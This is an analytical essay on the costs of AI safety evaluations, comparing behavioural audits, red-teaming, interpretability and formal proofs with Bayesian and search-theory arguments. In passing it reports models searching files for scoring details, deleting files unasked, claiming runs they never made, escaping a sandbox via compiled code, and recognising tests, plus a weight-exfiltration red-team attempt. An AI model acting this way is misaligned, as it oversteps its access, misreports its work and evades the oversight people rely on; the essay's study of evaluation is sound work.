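# Why cheap safety checks crowd out expensive deep methods in AI labs

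## The safety checks a lab can run and what each costs

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving its users. It does this mostly by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. A lab can also study the computations inside the model, or prove mathematically that the model or the software around it has some property. These methods are usually slower, but they might expose a fault that the model's behaviour during a test does not show.

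Most of the safety results labs report come from quick behavioural tests, and one explanation is economic. A lab may pay for months of slow study without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, whereas a quick test almost always produces a number before the deadline. Labs may therefore choose cheap checks over deeper methods that would have been worth their cost. They may also choose quick tests because those tests work. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the checks are and what a lab spends on each.

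### From a trained model to a release decision

Testing starts while the model is still in training. Anthropic runs automated tests on several snapshots saved during training. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model announced that April, describes the later steps. Specialists in each area of risk write up their findings, and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model changes its overall assessment of risk. Outside groups, including government bodies, run their own tests.

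OpenAI divides the work differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

The system card is the public document in which a lab reports the tests it ran on a model. The one for Anthropic's Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to selected partners who would use it for defence. Labs have also begun to require checks before their own staff first use a model. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most internal use for a 24-hour review, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)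 reports that GPT‑6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

### Behavioural evaluation

In a behavioural evaluation, testers give a model tasks or scenarios and score what it does. They only need to send text to the model and read its output, which researchers call black-box access. In the simplest form, a tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals.

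Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is a more elaborate version. It uses about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by staff, which cover attempts at misuse, openings for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and ordinary requests. A second AI model, the investigator, takes one description and writes the instructions and user messages for the model being tested, called the target. The investigator either makes up the results of the target's actions or connects the target to a real but isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10 on each.

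Anthropic ran 2,300 such sessions for Mythos Preview because two investigator models each worked through the whole list. One was a version of the older Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards, and the other was Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic had worried that a model might grade its own outputs leniently, but it compared the two sets of results and found no sign of this.

The output is one bar chart for each dimension, with a bar and an error range for each model. Based on these and other tests, Anthropic reported that behaviours related to deception had fallen by more than half since Opus 4.6.

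That statement compares two models, and the audit is best at comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 records that by September the list had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and the audit to about 4,100 sessions. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. An average therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic says the absolute values are often hard to interpret. It also says the audit has thin coverage of very long sessions, several AI systems working together, and languages other than English. Flaws in the simulated computers can also reveal to the model that it is in a test.

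OpenAI avoids some of the artificiality by basing its test on real work. It ran GPT‑6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT‑5.6 Sol.

### Red-teaming sprints

A red-teaming sprint is a short, intensive attempt by people or models to provoke harmful behaviour. The testers change their approach as they learn what works, where an ordinary evaluation puts the same questions to every model. (Anthropic's audit sits somewhere in between, since the investigator improvises around a fixed scenario.)

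Anthropic recruited more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to test how much Mythos Preview would help someone plan a biological attack worse than COVID-19. Each specialist rated the help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the kind of rare insight only a world-leading expert could offer). A second scale, from 0 to 3, measured whether the resulting plan could work.

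Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. If at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, gave a 4, that would suggest it could help with new ones. The median was 2. Two biology specialists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The specialists also wrote that the model saved them weeks of reading, but that it tended to propose over-engineered plans and stated guesses as confidently as established facts.

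A sprint can be much smaller than this. During the 24-hour review, security specialists tried to get an early version of the model to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. It refused, and in one case it told the user about the malicious instructions. This result is reassuring only about the attacks the specialists thought of that day.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. It requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and to the numbers the network produces as it runs. Interest in it has grown as models' behaviour has become harder to read. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment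 stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying that auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind with about nine billion parameters, each list has 3,584 entries. Researchers have several ways to extract readable information from these activations.

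A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from these numbers. Researchers collect activations from examples that have the property and examples that lack it, say honest and dishonest statements, and fit a weight for each entry. If $x$ is the list of activations, the typical probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

and its output is a probability for each token or each transcript.

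In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations $x$ while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. They often find the direction by contrasting activations on different inputs. Anthropic, for instance, derives a direction for an emotion using activations on stories whose characters feel that emotion.

For both of these the researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to split activations into many separate, more readable features without any such list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

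$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that remain. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations and the second counts the non-zero entries. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a candidate feature, and it arrives without a name. Researchers look at passages of text where it is active and decide what they have in common. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), one feature responds to "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", so it seems to have something to do with idioms.

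Anthropic used all of these ideas on Mythos Preview. It trained an SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and picked out features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Software grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the dull ones, such as those where the model was only writing fiction, and people read the most worrying. In one, a feature that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for anything about how its task would be scored. The reader gets an excerpt with highlighted words beside the feature's label, which is a lead to follow up.

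Steering can provide more evidence about causes. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with various directions added to its activations. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while directions for negative emotions and for a careful, rigorous persona made them less likely. Strengthening the features for rule-breaking encouraged the destructive action in some contexts and led to caution or refusal in others. That finding is real, but it is hard to base a release decision on it.

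In September Anthropic used a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one token and describes them in English. An early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 had told a user that one version of a game-playing program won clearly "in my runs", though the model could not run anything. The description at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic had warned in April that a related tool sometimes invented details, so one such description is weaker evidence than the same idea appearing at many tokens.

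### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a system has a stated property. An engineer writes the property as a theorem in a precise mathematical language and builds a proof, then a small, trusted program checks every step and reports whether the proof is valid. If it is, the property holds for every input the theorem covers, including inputs nobody has tested.

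An incident in Anthropic's September card shows where this could help. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, from which the model could send code to a compiler on the outside. In one of thousands of trials the model sent code that, when compiled, fetched files it should not have been able to reach. The property that failed is easy to write down: for every program $p$ that the model submits,

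$$\mathrm{FilesRead}(\mathrm{compile}(p)) \subseteq \mathrm{FilesSubmitted}(p)$$

A correct proof of that statement would have ruled out the incident no matter which model was inside, as long as the real compiler and operating system behaved as the proof described.

The example also shows the limits of such proofs. The theorem covers only the software around the model and doesn't explain why the model went looking. Proving that the model itself is honest would first require a mathematical definition of honesty that fits a network with billions of parameters, and nobody has a usable one.

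### What goes into the cost

A safety check requires several kinds of resources, and a lab may have plenty of one and none of another. It takes resources to set up a check before it yields its first result, and more to run it on each new model. Calendar time matters separately from money because the lab has to decide on a release by a set date. Some checks need people who are hard to find, and some need access to model internals that only the developer has.

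The resources needed to set up SAEs are the best documented, thanks to Google DeepMind. For Gemma Scope, it trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 9B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. This took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. At one location in one layer of the 9B model, each token produces 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so eight billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. The team collected activations at three locations in each of 68 layers across the two models. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

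Google DeepMind had to repeat this work for its next family of models, Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and over a trillion trained parameters. The suite covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

These figures are for full coverage, which DeepMind wanted because outside researchers could not afford to build such a suite. Covering a single layer, as Anthropic did, must have taken a small fraction of the compute needed for a full suite on the same model. The 15% figure may not hold for much larger models, because the compute needed to train an SAE and to train the underlying model grow at different rates.

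Behavioural tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic can reuse its scenarios on the next model, but it dropped several biology tests from the Mythos Preview card because an earlier model had already reached the top of the scale. It keeps its internal scenarios private because a future model might recognise them if they had appeared in its training data. Part of the set-up cost therefore recurs every year or so, when someone has to write new, harder tests.

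Calendar time also limits which checks a lab can run on a final model. Anthropic's red-teaming exercises and trials with human participants took too long to run on the final Mythos Preview, so the company ran them on an earlier snapshot and then used quick automated tests to argue that the two versions had similar abilities. Its evidence about the released model from the slower checks therefore depended partly on the quick tests. Testers outside the labs have even less time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, and they can't do white-box work on a closed model unless the lab gives them access.

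Staff time is harder to assign to one family of checks. Anthropic says its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time", but that total includes both the behavioural tests and the work on internals. Even the automated audit takes staff time, because people have to read what it turns up.

| Check | Set-up | Each new model | Calendar time | Scarce staff | Access |
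|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Scenarios, investigator and judge | Computing power for thousands of sessions, plus reading | About a day at the fastest | Alignment researchers | Black-box |
| Expert red-teaming | Recruitment and scoring scales | The specialists' hours again | Too long for the final snapshot of Mythos Preview | Specialists such as virologists | Black-box, ideally without safeguards |
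| Probe | Labelled examples | A small classifier to retrain | Short | Some interpretability skill | White-box |
| Full SAE suite | Storage and large training runs | Most of the set-up again | Long | Interpretability researchers and engineers | White-box |
| Proof about a sandbox | Specification and proof | Nothing while the code stays the same | Long at first | Verification engineers | Source code of the sandbox |

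The last row is unusual because a proof about a sandbox can stay valid through many generations of models. Its cost per model may therefore end up low even if the first proof is expensive, depending on how hard proofs are to write.

### Cost and depth are separate

Behavioural checks can be cheap or costly, and so can deep checks, which look inside the model. The fixed list of harmful requests is cheap and behavioural, while Gemma Scope is costly and deep.

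Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described an expensive behavioural test to Axios. A client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, Canal said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had run a model, and the test would produce only a count of how many the model exploited. Each flaw also loses its value for the test once it becomes public.

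Trials with human participants take many hours of people's time. Anthropic gave twelve biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours each to write a laboratory protocol with help from Mythos Preview, so one arm of the experiment took up to 192 hours of skilled work. Their protocols contained 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for a group that had used Opus 4.6. Such a trial gives useful information without examining the model's internals.

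A probe for Gemma 2 9B needs only 3,585 parameters, one for each entry in the activations and one constant. A single SAE with 131,072 features on the same activations needs about 940 million, roughly a quarter of a million times as many. Lieberum and colleagues also contrast SAEs, which they call "highly expensive and difficult to train", with probing and steering. Running a trained probe adds one multiplication per activation entry to the model's normal computation.

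Labs are also automating the analysis of model internals, which lowers staff costs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An AI investigator with interpretability tools went through the transcripts of the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The score was 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts. This white-box result has the same format as the audit's own charts. cheema objects that the number doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

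The complaint applies to many cheap white-box checks. A probe can show that a property is present in the activations without explaining why the model acts as it does, which a deep method is supposed to do. Steering comes closer to identifying causes for little extra money, but its results can be as mixed as those for the rule-breaking features. A lab that insists on cheap checks can therefore still study its models' internals. If low cost is crowding anything out, it is probably the expensive attempts at explanation and proof, which require a lab to commit money and months of work before it knows whether they will produce an answer.

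## Inconclusive attempts and how their cost changes the best choice

Quick tests can also end without an answer. Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for signs of misalignment, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo could not tell how much weight to give its good behaviour. Better experiments would have taken a long time to build, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes a summary co-written by Apollo, according to which the testing is evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment.

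### What makes an attempt inconclusive

An inconclusive attempt is a study, finished or abandoned, that leaves the decision-maker's estimate of risk about where it was. Medical statisticians have a more exact version of the idea. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, define an indeterminate test result as one with a likelihood ratio of 1. This ratio compares how often a result turns up in people who have a condition with how often it turns up in people who don't. For a possible fault in a model and a test result $r$, it is

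$$LR = \frac{P(r \mid \text{fault})}{P(r \mid \text{no fault})}$$

and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives

$$\text{odds of a fault after the test} = LR \times \text{odds before}$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Few real results have a ratio of exactly 1, so a lab has to decide how small a change to count as no change, and it should do so before it sees the result. Other attempts produce nothing to put into the formula. Stahlmann and colleagues call a medical result uninterpretable when, for example, the image is too poor to read. An interpretability project that stops because its tools don't work on the new model also produces nothing to put into the formula.

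Unlike an inconclusive attempt, a negative result should lower the estimated chance that the model is faulty, because the check would probably have found a fault if there had been one. A false alarm flags a sound model and wrongly raises the estimate, while a false reassurance passes a faulty model and wrongly lowers it. An inconclusive attempt wastes time but misleads no one unless someone reports it as a pass. For example, Apollo's testers found no egregious misalignment, and a careless summary could have reported only that.

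Whether a study is conclusive also depends on the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless stand-in tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. About half had the leading models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or roughly 22,600 hours in total.

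Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the main result was wide, ranging from a success rate three quarters lower with models to one 2.6 times as high. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62).

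The result is some evidence against a tenfold gain, but it does little to distinguish a twofold gain from none, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two new models came out while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case for frontier models.

A cheaper study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), produced a much clearer result. It tested beginners on biology problems at a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But that does not settle whether a beginner can do the work by hand, which the laboratory trial was meant to test.

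Inconclusive attempts are easy to leave out of the record, which makes a method look better than it is. Stahlmann and colleagues report that 40% of studies of one kind of heart scan excluded missing or inconclusive results, which can overstate accuracy. Suppose a team uses a deep method 100 times, gets 30 answers, and 27 of them are right. The method is 90% accurate when it answers, but a lab deciding whether to start a new attempt should expect a correct answer 27% of the time.

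### Scores that should move nobody

A behavioural evaluation can be inconclusive even though it always returns a score. Under the definition, it is conclusive only if the score would probably have been different had the risk been different.

Anthropic, for example, built its tests of AI research skill so that a low score would rule out a model being able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher there. Opus 4.6 got top scores on most of them, and Anthropic wrote that they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling this out. The scores were also little evidence that the model could do the job, because short tasks leave out most of what a researcher does. If a model would get a top score whether or not it could do the job, the likelihood ratio of that score is close to 1. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace such a researcher.

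A test can be hard to interpret even when a model scores well below the maximum. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of "creative biology" questions, and biologists with PhDs scored 0.14 on a subset of them. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on these questions to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but it does not know what score should cause alarm. It therefore treats the test as a weak signal of progress between models.

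One response is to define an inconclusive zone in advance. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out a given level of concern, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as a reason for more evaluation. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) compares ways to draw such zones for medical tests and warns that methods aimed at high certainty can exclude large groups of patients. A lab faces the same trade-off, because a wider inconclusive zone makes the scores outside it more trustworthy but leaves more models inside it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's revised safety policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models pass the available tests but the evidence can't support a strong public case that the risk is high.

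The behavioural audit has a related weakness when the fault is rare. Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 came from around 100,000 queries to the model, built on about 750 starting instructions, and the company says a low score is no strong guarantee that a behaviour will never appear in real use. Suppose a dangerous behaviour turns up once in a million queries, at random. The chance of seeing it at least once in the audit is

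$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 10\%$$

so nine faulty models in ten would look clean. (The real figure could be better, because the audit goes looking for trouble, or worse, because many queries share a starting instruction.) The same clean result would be strong evidence against a behaviour that appears once in a thousand queries. A single chart can therefore be conclusive about common misbehaviour and nearly worthless on rare catastrophes.

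### Cost per conclusive answer

The examples from here on use invented numbers, picked to keep the arithmetic simple.

If an attempt takes $c$ days and has a chance $q$ of producing an answer, each answer takes $c/q$ days on average. A cheap check that takes 3 days and produces an answer 90% of the time takes about 3.3 days per answer. A deep method that takes 30 days and produces an answer 30% of the time takes 100 days per answer, 70 of which are spent on inconclusive attempts. The deep method therefore takes ten times as long per attempt but thirty times as long per answer.

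The formula works best as an average over many separate projects. A lab that keeps retrying needs $1/q$ attempts on average, but only if each attempt is independent of the others. Even then, there is a 24% chance that the first four deep attempts all fail, after 120 days of work. Failures are also likely to be related, since tools that fail on a model the first time may fail again the second time. A team that can recognise a hopeless project early spends less time. If it knew for certain by day 10 whether an attempt would succeed, and stopped those that wouldn't, the average attempt would take $10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 16$ days and each answer about 53.

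A deadline changes the comparison more than any of this. Suppose the lab has 14 days between having a testable model and deciding whether to deploy it. Four cheap checks fit in that time, but a 30-day study doesn't, so it can't inform that decision. It may still help with the next model, or with a later decision to add safeguards or withdraw this one.

Fourteen days is a plausible figure. Anthropic had published the system card for Opus 4.6 by February 6, 13 days after Apollo first got access to a version of it. A lab can gain some time by starting on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

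Comparing methods by days per conclusive answer also assumes that every answer is equally valuable. An answer that takes a lab 3.3 days and one that takes 100 may provide very different amounts of reassurance.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious fault. A check has a detection rate $d$, the share of real faults it would catch, and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of sound models it flags by mistake. If the prior chance of a fault is $\pi$ and the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

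$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With false alarms at 5%, a check that catches 30% of faults leaves

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = 7.6\%$$

and a check that catches 90% leaves 1.2%. Both reports would say that the model passed. After the weaker check the lab is still carrying about three quarters of the risk it started with, and after the stronger one about an eighth.

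A flag from the weaker check is more informative than a pass. It raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, while a flag from the stronger check raises it to 67%. A check with a low detection rate can give a lab good reason to suspect a model, but little reason to clear one. If the detection rate fell to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, both passes and flags would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and every run would be inconclusive despite producing a verdict.

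These detection rates apply only when a check gives a conclusive result. Suppose the weaker check takes 3 days and is conclusive 90% of the time, while the stronger check takes 30 days and is conclusive 30% of the time. If a fault exists, one attempt at the weaker check finds it with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$, and one attempt at the stronger check finds it with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 = 27\%$. The stronger check takes ten times as long for the same chance of finding the fault, but passing it is much stronger evidence that the model has no fault.

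In the same 30 days, the lab could run ten different quick checks. If their errors were independent, they would catch an existing fault about 96% of the time, and the lab would have little need for the deep method. They would also flag a sound model about 37% of the time, leaving the lab with many false alarms to investigate. If all ten could detect only the same 30% of faults, running them all would still catch no more than 30%. On these numbers, the case for the deep method depends almost entirely on whether the quick checks miss the same faults.

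### Checks with the same blind spot

The table shows what remains of the 10% risk after a model passes everything.

| Checks the model passed | Chance a faulty model passes | Chance a sound model passes | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that catches 30% of faults | 70% | 95% | 7.6% |
| One that catches 90% | 10% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Five independent checks at 30% each | 17% | 77% | 2.4% |
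| Five at 30% that always agree | 70% | 95% | 7.6% |
| Five at 30% that miss the same faults but raise separate false alarms | 70% | 77% | 9.1% |

Passing five independent checks gives the lab most of the reassurance it would get from passing the single strong one. Five checks that always agree give no more information than one. In the last row, five passes reassure the lab less than one pass does. The extra checks catch no extra faults, so a faulty model passes all five as often as it would pass one, but each extra check could fail a sound model by accident, so sound models pass all five less often.

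Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making models safe. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. They compared seven methods, mostly ways of training a model, against seven conditions in which a method might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how correlated a lab's tests are.

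Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a method that fails in different ways from existing ones over a more reliable method that fails in the same ways. For example, if a lab's only check catches 30% of faults, upgrading it to catch those and another 20% brings the total to 50%, while adding an independent check that also catches 30% brings it to 51%.

One reason to expect behavioural checks to overlap is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them for that same reason. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was an evaluation. It was right 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5.

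Using similar models as testers is another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the use of one family of AI models to write, defend and test software. A flaw that the whole family tends to miss can enter when the software is written and remain undetected through defence and testing. The paper also cites earlier findings that models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. In Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6, a version of Opus 4.5 both conducted the investigations and scored them. Anthropic also ran a smaller, public version of the audit in which models from three developers did the scoring, which should reduce this overlap.

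Looking inside a model may miss different faults from testing its behaviour, though it doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Dung and Mai note that methods based on a model's internal representations could fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable representation to find. A behavioural test could fail because the model recognises it as a test. Statisticians who combine medical tests often assume that the tests' errors are unrelated once the patient's true condition is known, but Stahlmann and colleagues caution that this does not always hold. A lab would have to measure how often its checks miss the same faults, by running several checks on the same faulty models and recording which faults each one missed.

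### Weitzman's search rule

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. He imagines a set of closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an unknown prize with known odds. The searcher, whom he names Pandora, opens one box at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

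Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, called its reservation price or index. The index is the guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open boxes from the highest index to the lowest, and stop once her best prize so far exceeds the index of every unopened box.

For a box that holds a prize $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the index $z$ makes the cost of opening equal to the expected gain over the certain prize. With no discounting for time,

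$$c = p(R - z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a cheap check costs 1 and has a 0.9 chance of yielding an answer worth 10. Its index is $10 - 1/0.9 \approx 8.9$. A deep method costs 30 and has a 0.3 chance of yielding an answer worth 200, so its index is $200 - 30/0.3 = 100$. Pandora tries the deep method first because its index is higher.

The term $c/p$ is the cost per conclusive answer. When every prize is the same, Weitzman's rule reduces to opening the boxes in order of $c/p$, lowest first, so ranking checks by cost per answer is correct in that case. The deep method comes first here only because its answer is worth twenty times as much. With the other numbers unchanged, it stays first as long as its chance of success is above about 16%. Below 15%, its expected payoff no longer covers its cost, and Pandora should not open it at all.

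*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains the intuition using an example of Weitzman's. If Pandora would go on to open the risky box whatever she found in the safe one, opening the safe one first doesn't help her decide what to do next. Here, too, she goes on to the deep method whether or not the cheap check succeeds, because the cheap check's prize of 10 is far below the deep method's index of 100. She saves the cheap check's fee if she starts with the deep method and it succeeds.

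That saving is small. The expected values are:

- Deep method first, then the cheap check if it fails: $-30 + 0.3 \times 200 + 0.7 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 35.6$
- Cheap check first, then the deep method: 35.3
- Cheap check alone: 8

Trying the methods in the wrong order loses 0.3, while never trying the deep method loses 27.6. The order also makes little difference in Weitzman's example, where a firm can develop a dependable technology or a riskier one that takes longer and fails 80% of the time. Trying the risky one first is better, but it raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3. A lab that runs its cheap checks first may therefore lose little, but it loses far more if it stops there when the deep method was worth trying.

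### Where safety checks break the rule

Pandora keeps one prize and discards the rest, which suits a firm that needs a single production process. A lab can use several safety results at once, since a test for biological knowledge and a study of deception answer different questions. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that Weitzman's solution does not address problems where the payoff depends on all the prizes found. If the values add, the lab can judge each check separately and should run every one whose expected payoff exceeds its cost. In the example, the cheap check returns 9 for a cost of 1 and the deep method returns 60 for a cost of 30, so the lab should run both, in either order. In practice, the values add only partly, because a second result is worth less when it covers the same faults as the first.

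The rule also assumes that Pandora has unlimited time. Weitzman shows that it can fail when she may open only some of the boxes. In his example, a firm that can develop only one technology should choose the dependable one, even though it should start with the risky one when it can try both. He adds that a fixed deadline generally shifts the best policy towards safer options. The preference for risky, valuable projects is therefore weaker in a release window, and a deep method that can't finish in time is no longer an option.

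Weitzman also assumed that the prizes are independent. When they are correlated, opening one box reveals something about the others, and he thought it plausible that a highly informative box should be opened earlier. This is a reason to run one of a group of similar safety tests early and spend less on the rest. Exact answers are hard to get. In *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) studied a version in which the searcher minimises total cost, and proved that the rule stays within a bounded factor of a benchmark. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) puts the factor at four, but cites negative results about getting close to the best fully adaptive search. A guarantee that allows four times the benchmark's cost gives a lab little help in scheduling particular tests.

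One of the other variants listed in the same 2025 paper fits AI labs well. The searcher may take a box without opening it and receive whatever is inside. Similarly, a lab can release a model without running a check and accept the unknown risk. Skipping the check is then an alternative to every method on the lab's list, and it costs nothing at the time of the decision. Its appeal also depends on who receives the payoff of 200, since much of the benefit of finding a dangerous fault may go to people outside the lab.

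### When cheap checks should come first

Cheap checks should come first when they can end the search. If a model fails a basic test badly enough that the lab will send it back for more training whatever else it learns, there is no point in spending 30 days on that version. Suppose the cheap check costs $c_1$ and has a probability $a_1$ of stopping the release, and the deep method has a cost $c_2$ and a probability $a_2$. The expected cost is

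$$c_1 + (1-a_1)c_2 \ \text{ with the cheap check first,} \qquad c_2 + (1-a_2)c_1 \ \text{ with the deep method first}$$

and the cheap check should go first whenever $c_1/a_1 < c_2/a_2$. Suppose that both checks always answer, with the detection and false-alarm rates used above, and that any flag stops the release. The 3-day check then stops 7.5% of models and the 30-day one 13.5%. Starting with the cheap check takes 30.8 days on average, compared with 32.6 the other way round. The advantage disappears if a cheap flag only prompts further study, which would be sensible given that 60% of those flags are false.

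Weitzman gives another reason to start with a cheap option. A modest project that brings some benefit while the search continues can be worth doing first, even if it's unlikely to be the final choice. A quick check has this kind of immediate benefit when it catches an obvious fault before a lab's own staff start using the model.

Running cheap checks first is a mistake if the lab stops testing after a pass. A pass on the 30% check still leaves a 7.6% chance of a serious fault, and if the deep method was worth running at 10%, it is probably still worth running at 7.6%. Running cheap checks first can also delay a deep study that the lab was going to do anyway. Waiting three days for the cheap results could make a 12-day study miss a 14-day deadline. If different people do the two kinds of work, the lab can start both on the first day. Weitzman's model doesn't allow for that, because Pandora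 opens her boxes one at a time.

A cheap test can also lose its ability to end the search as models improve. Anthropic's rule-out tests used to work as the formula recommends, because a low score on short, automated tasks let the company skip slower studies of a dangerous ability. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. After that, the cheap tests could no longer settle the question, and Anthropic had to rely on trials with human participants and expert judgement.

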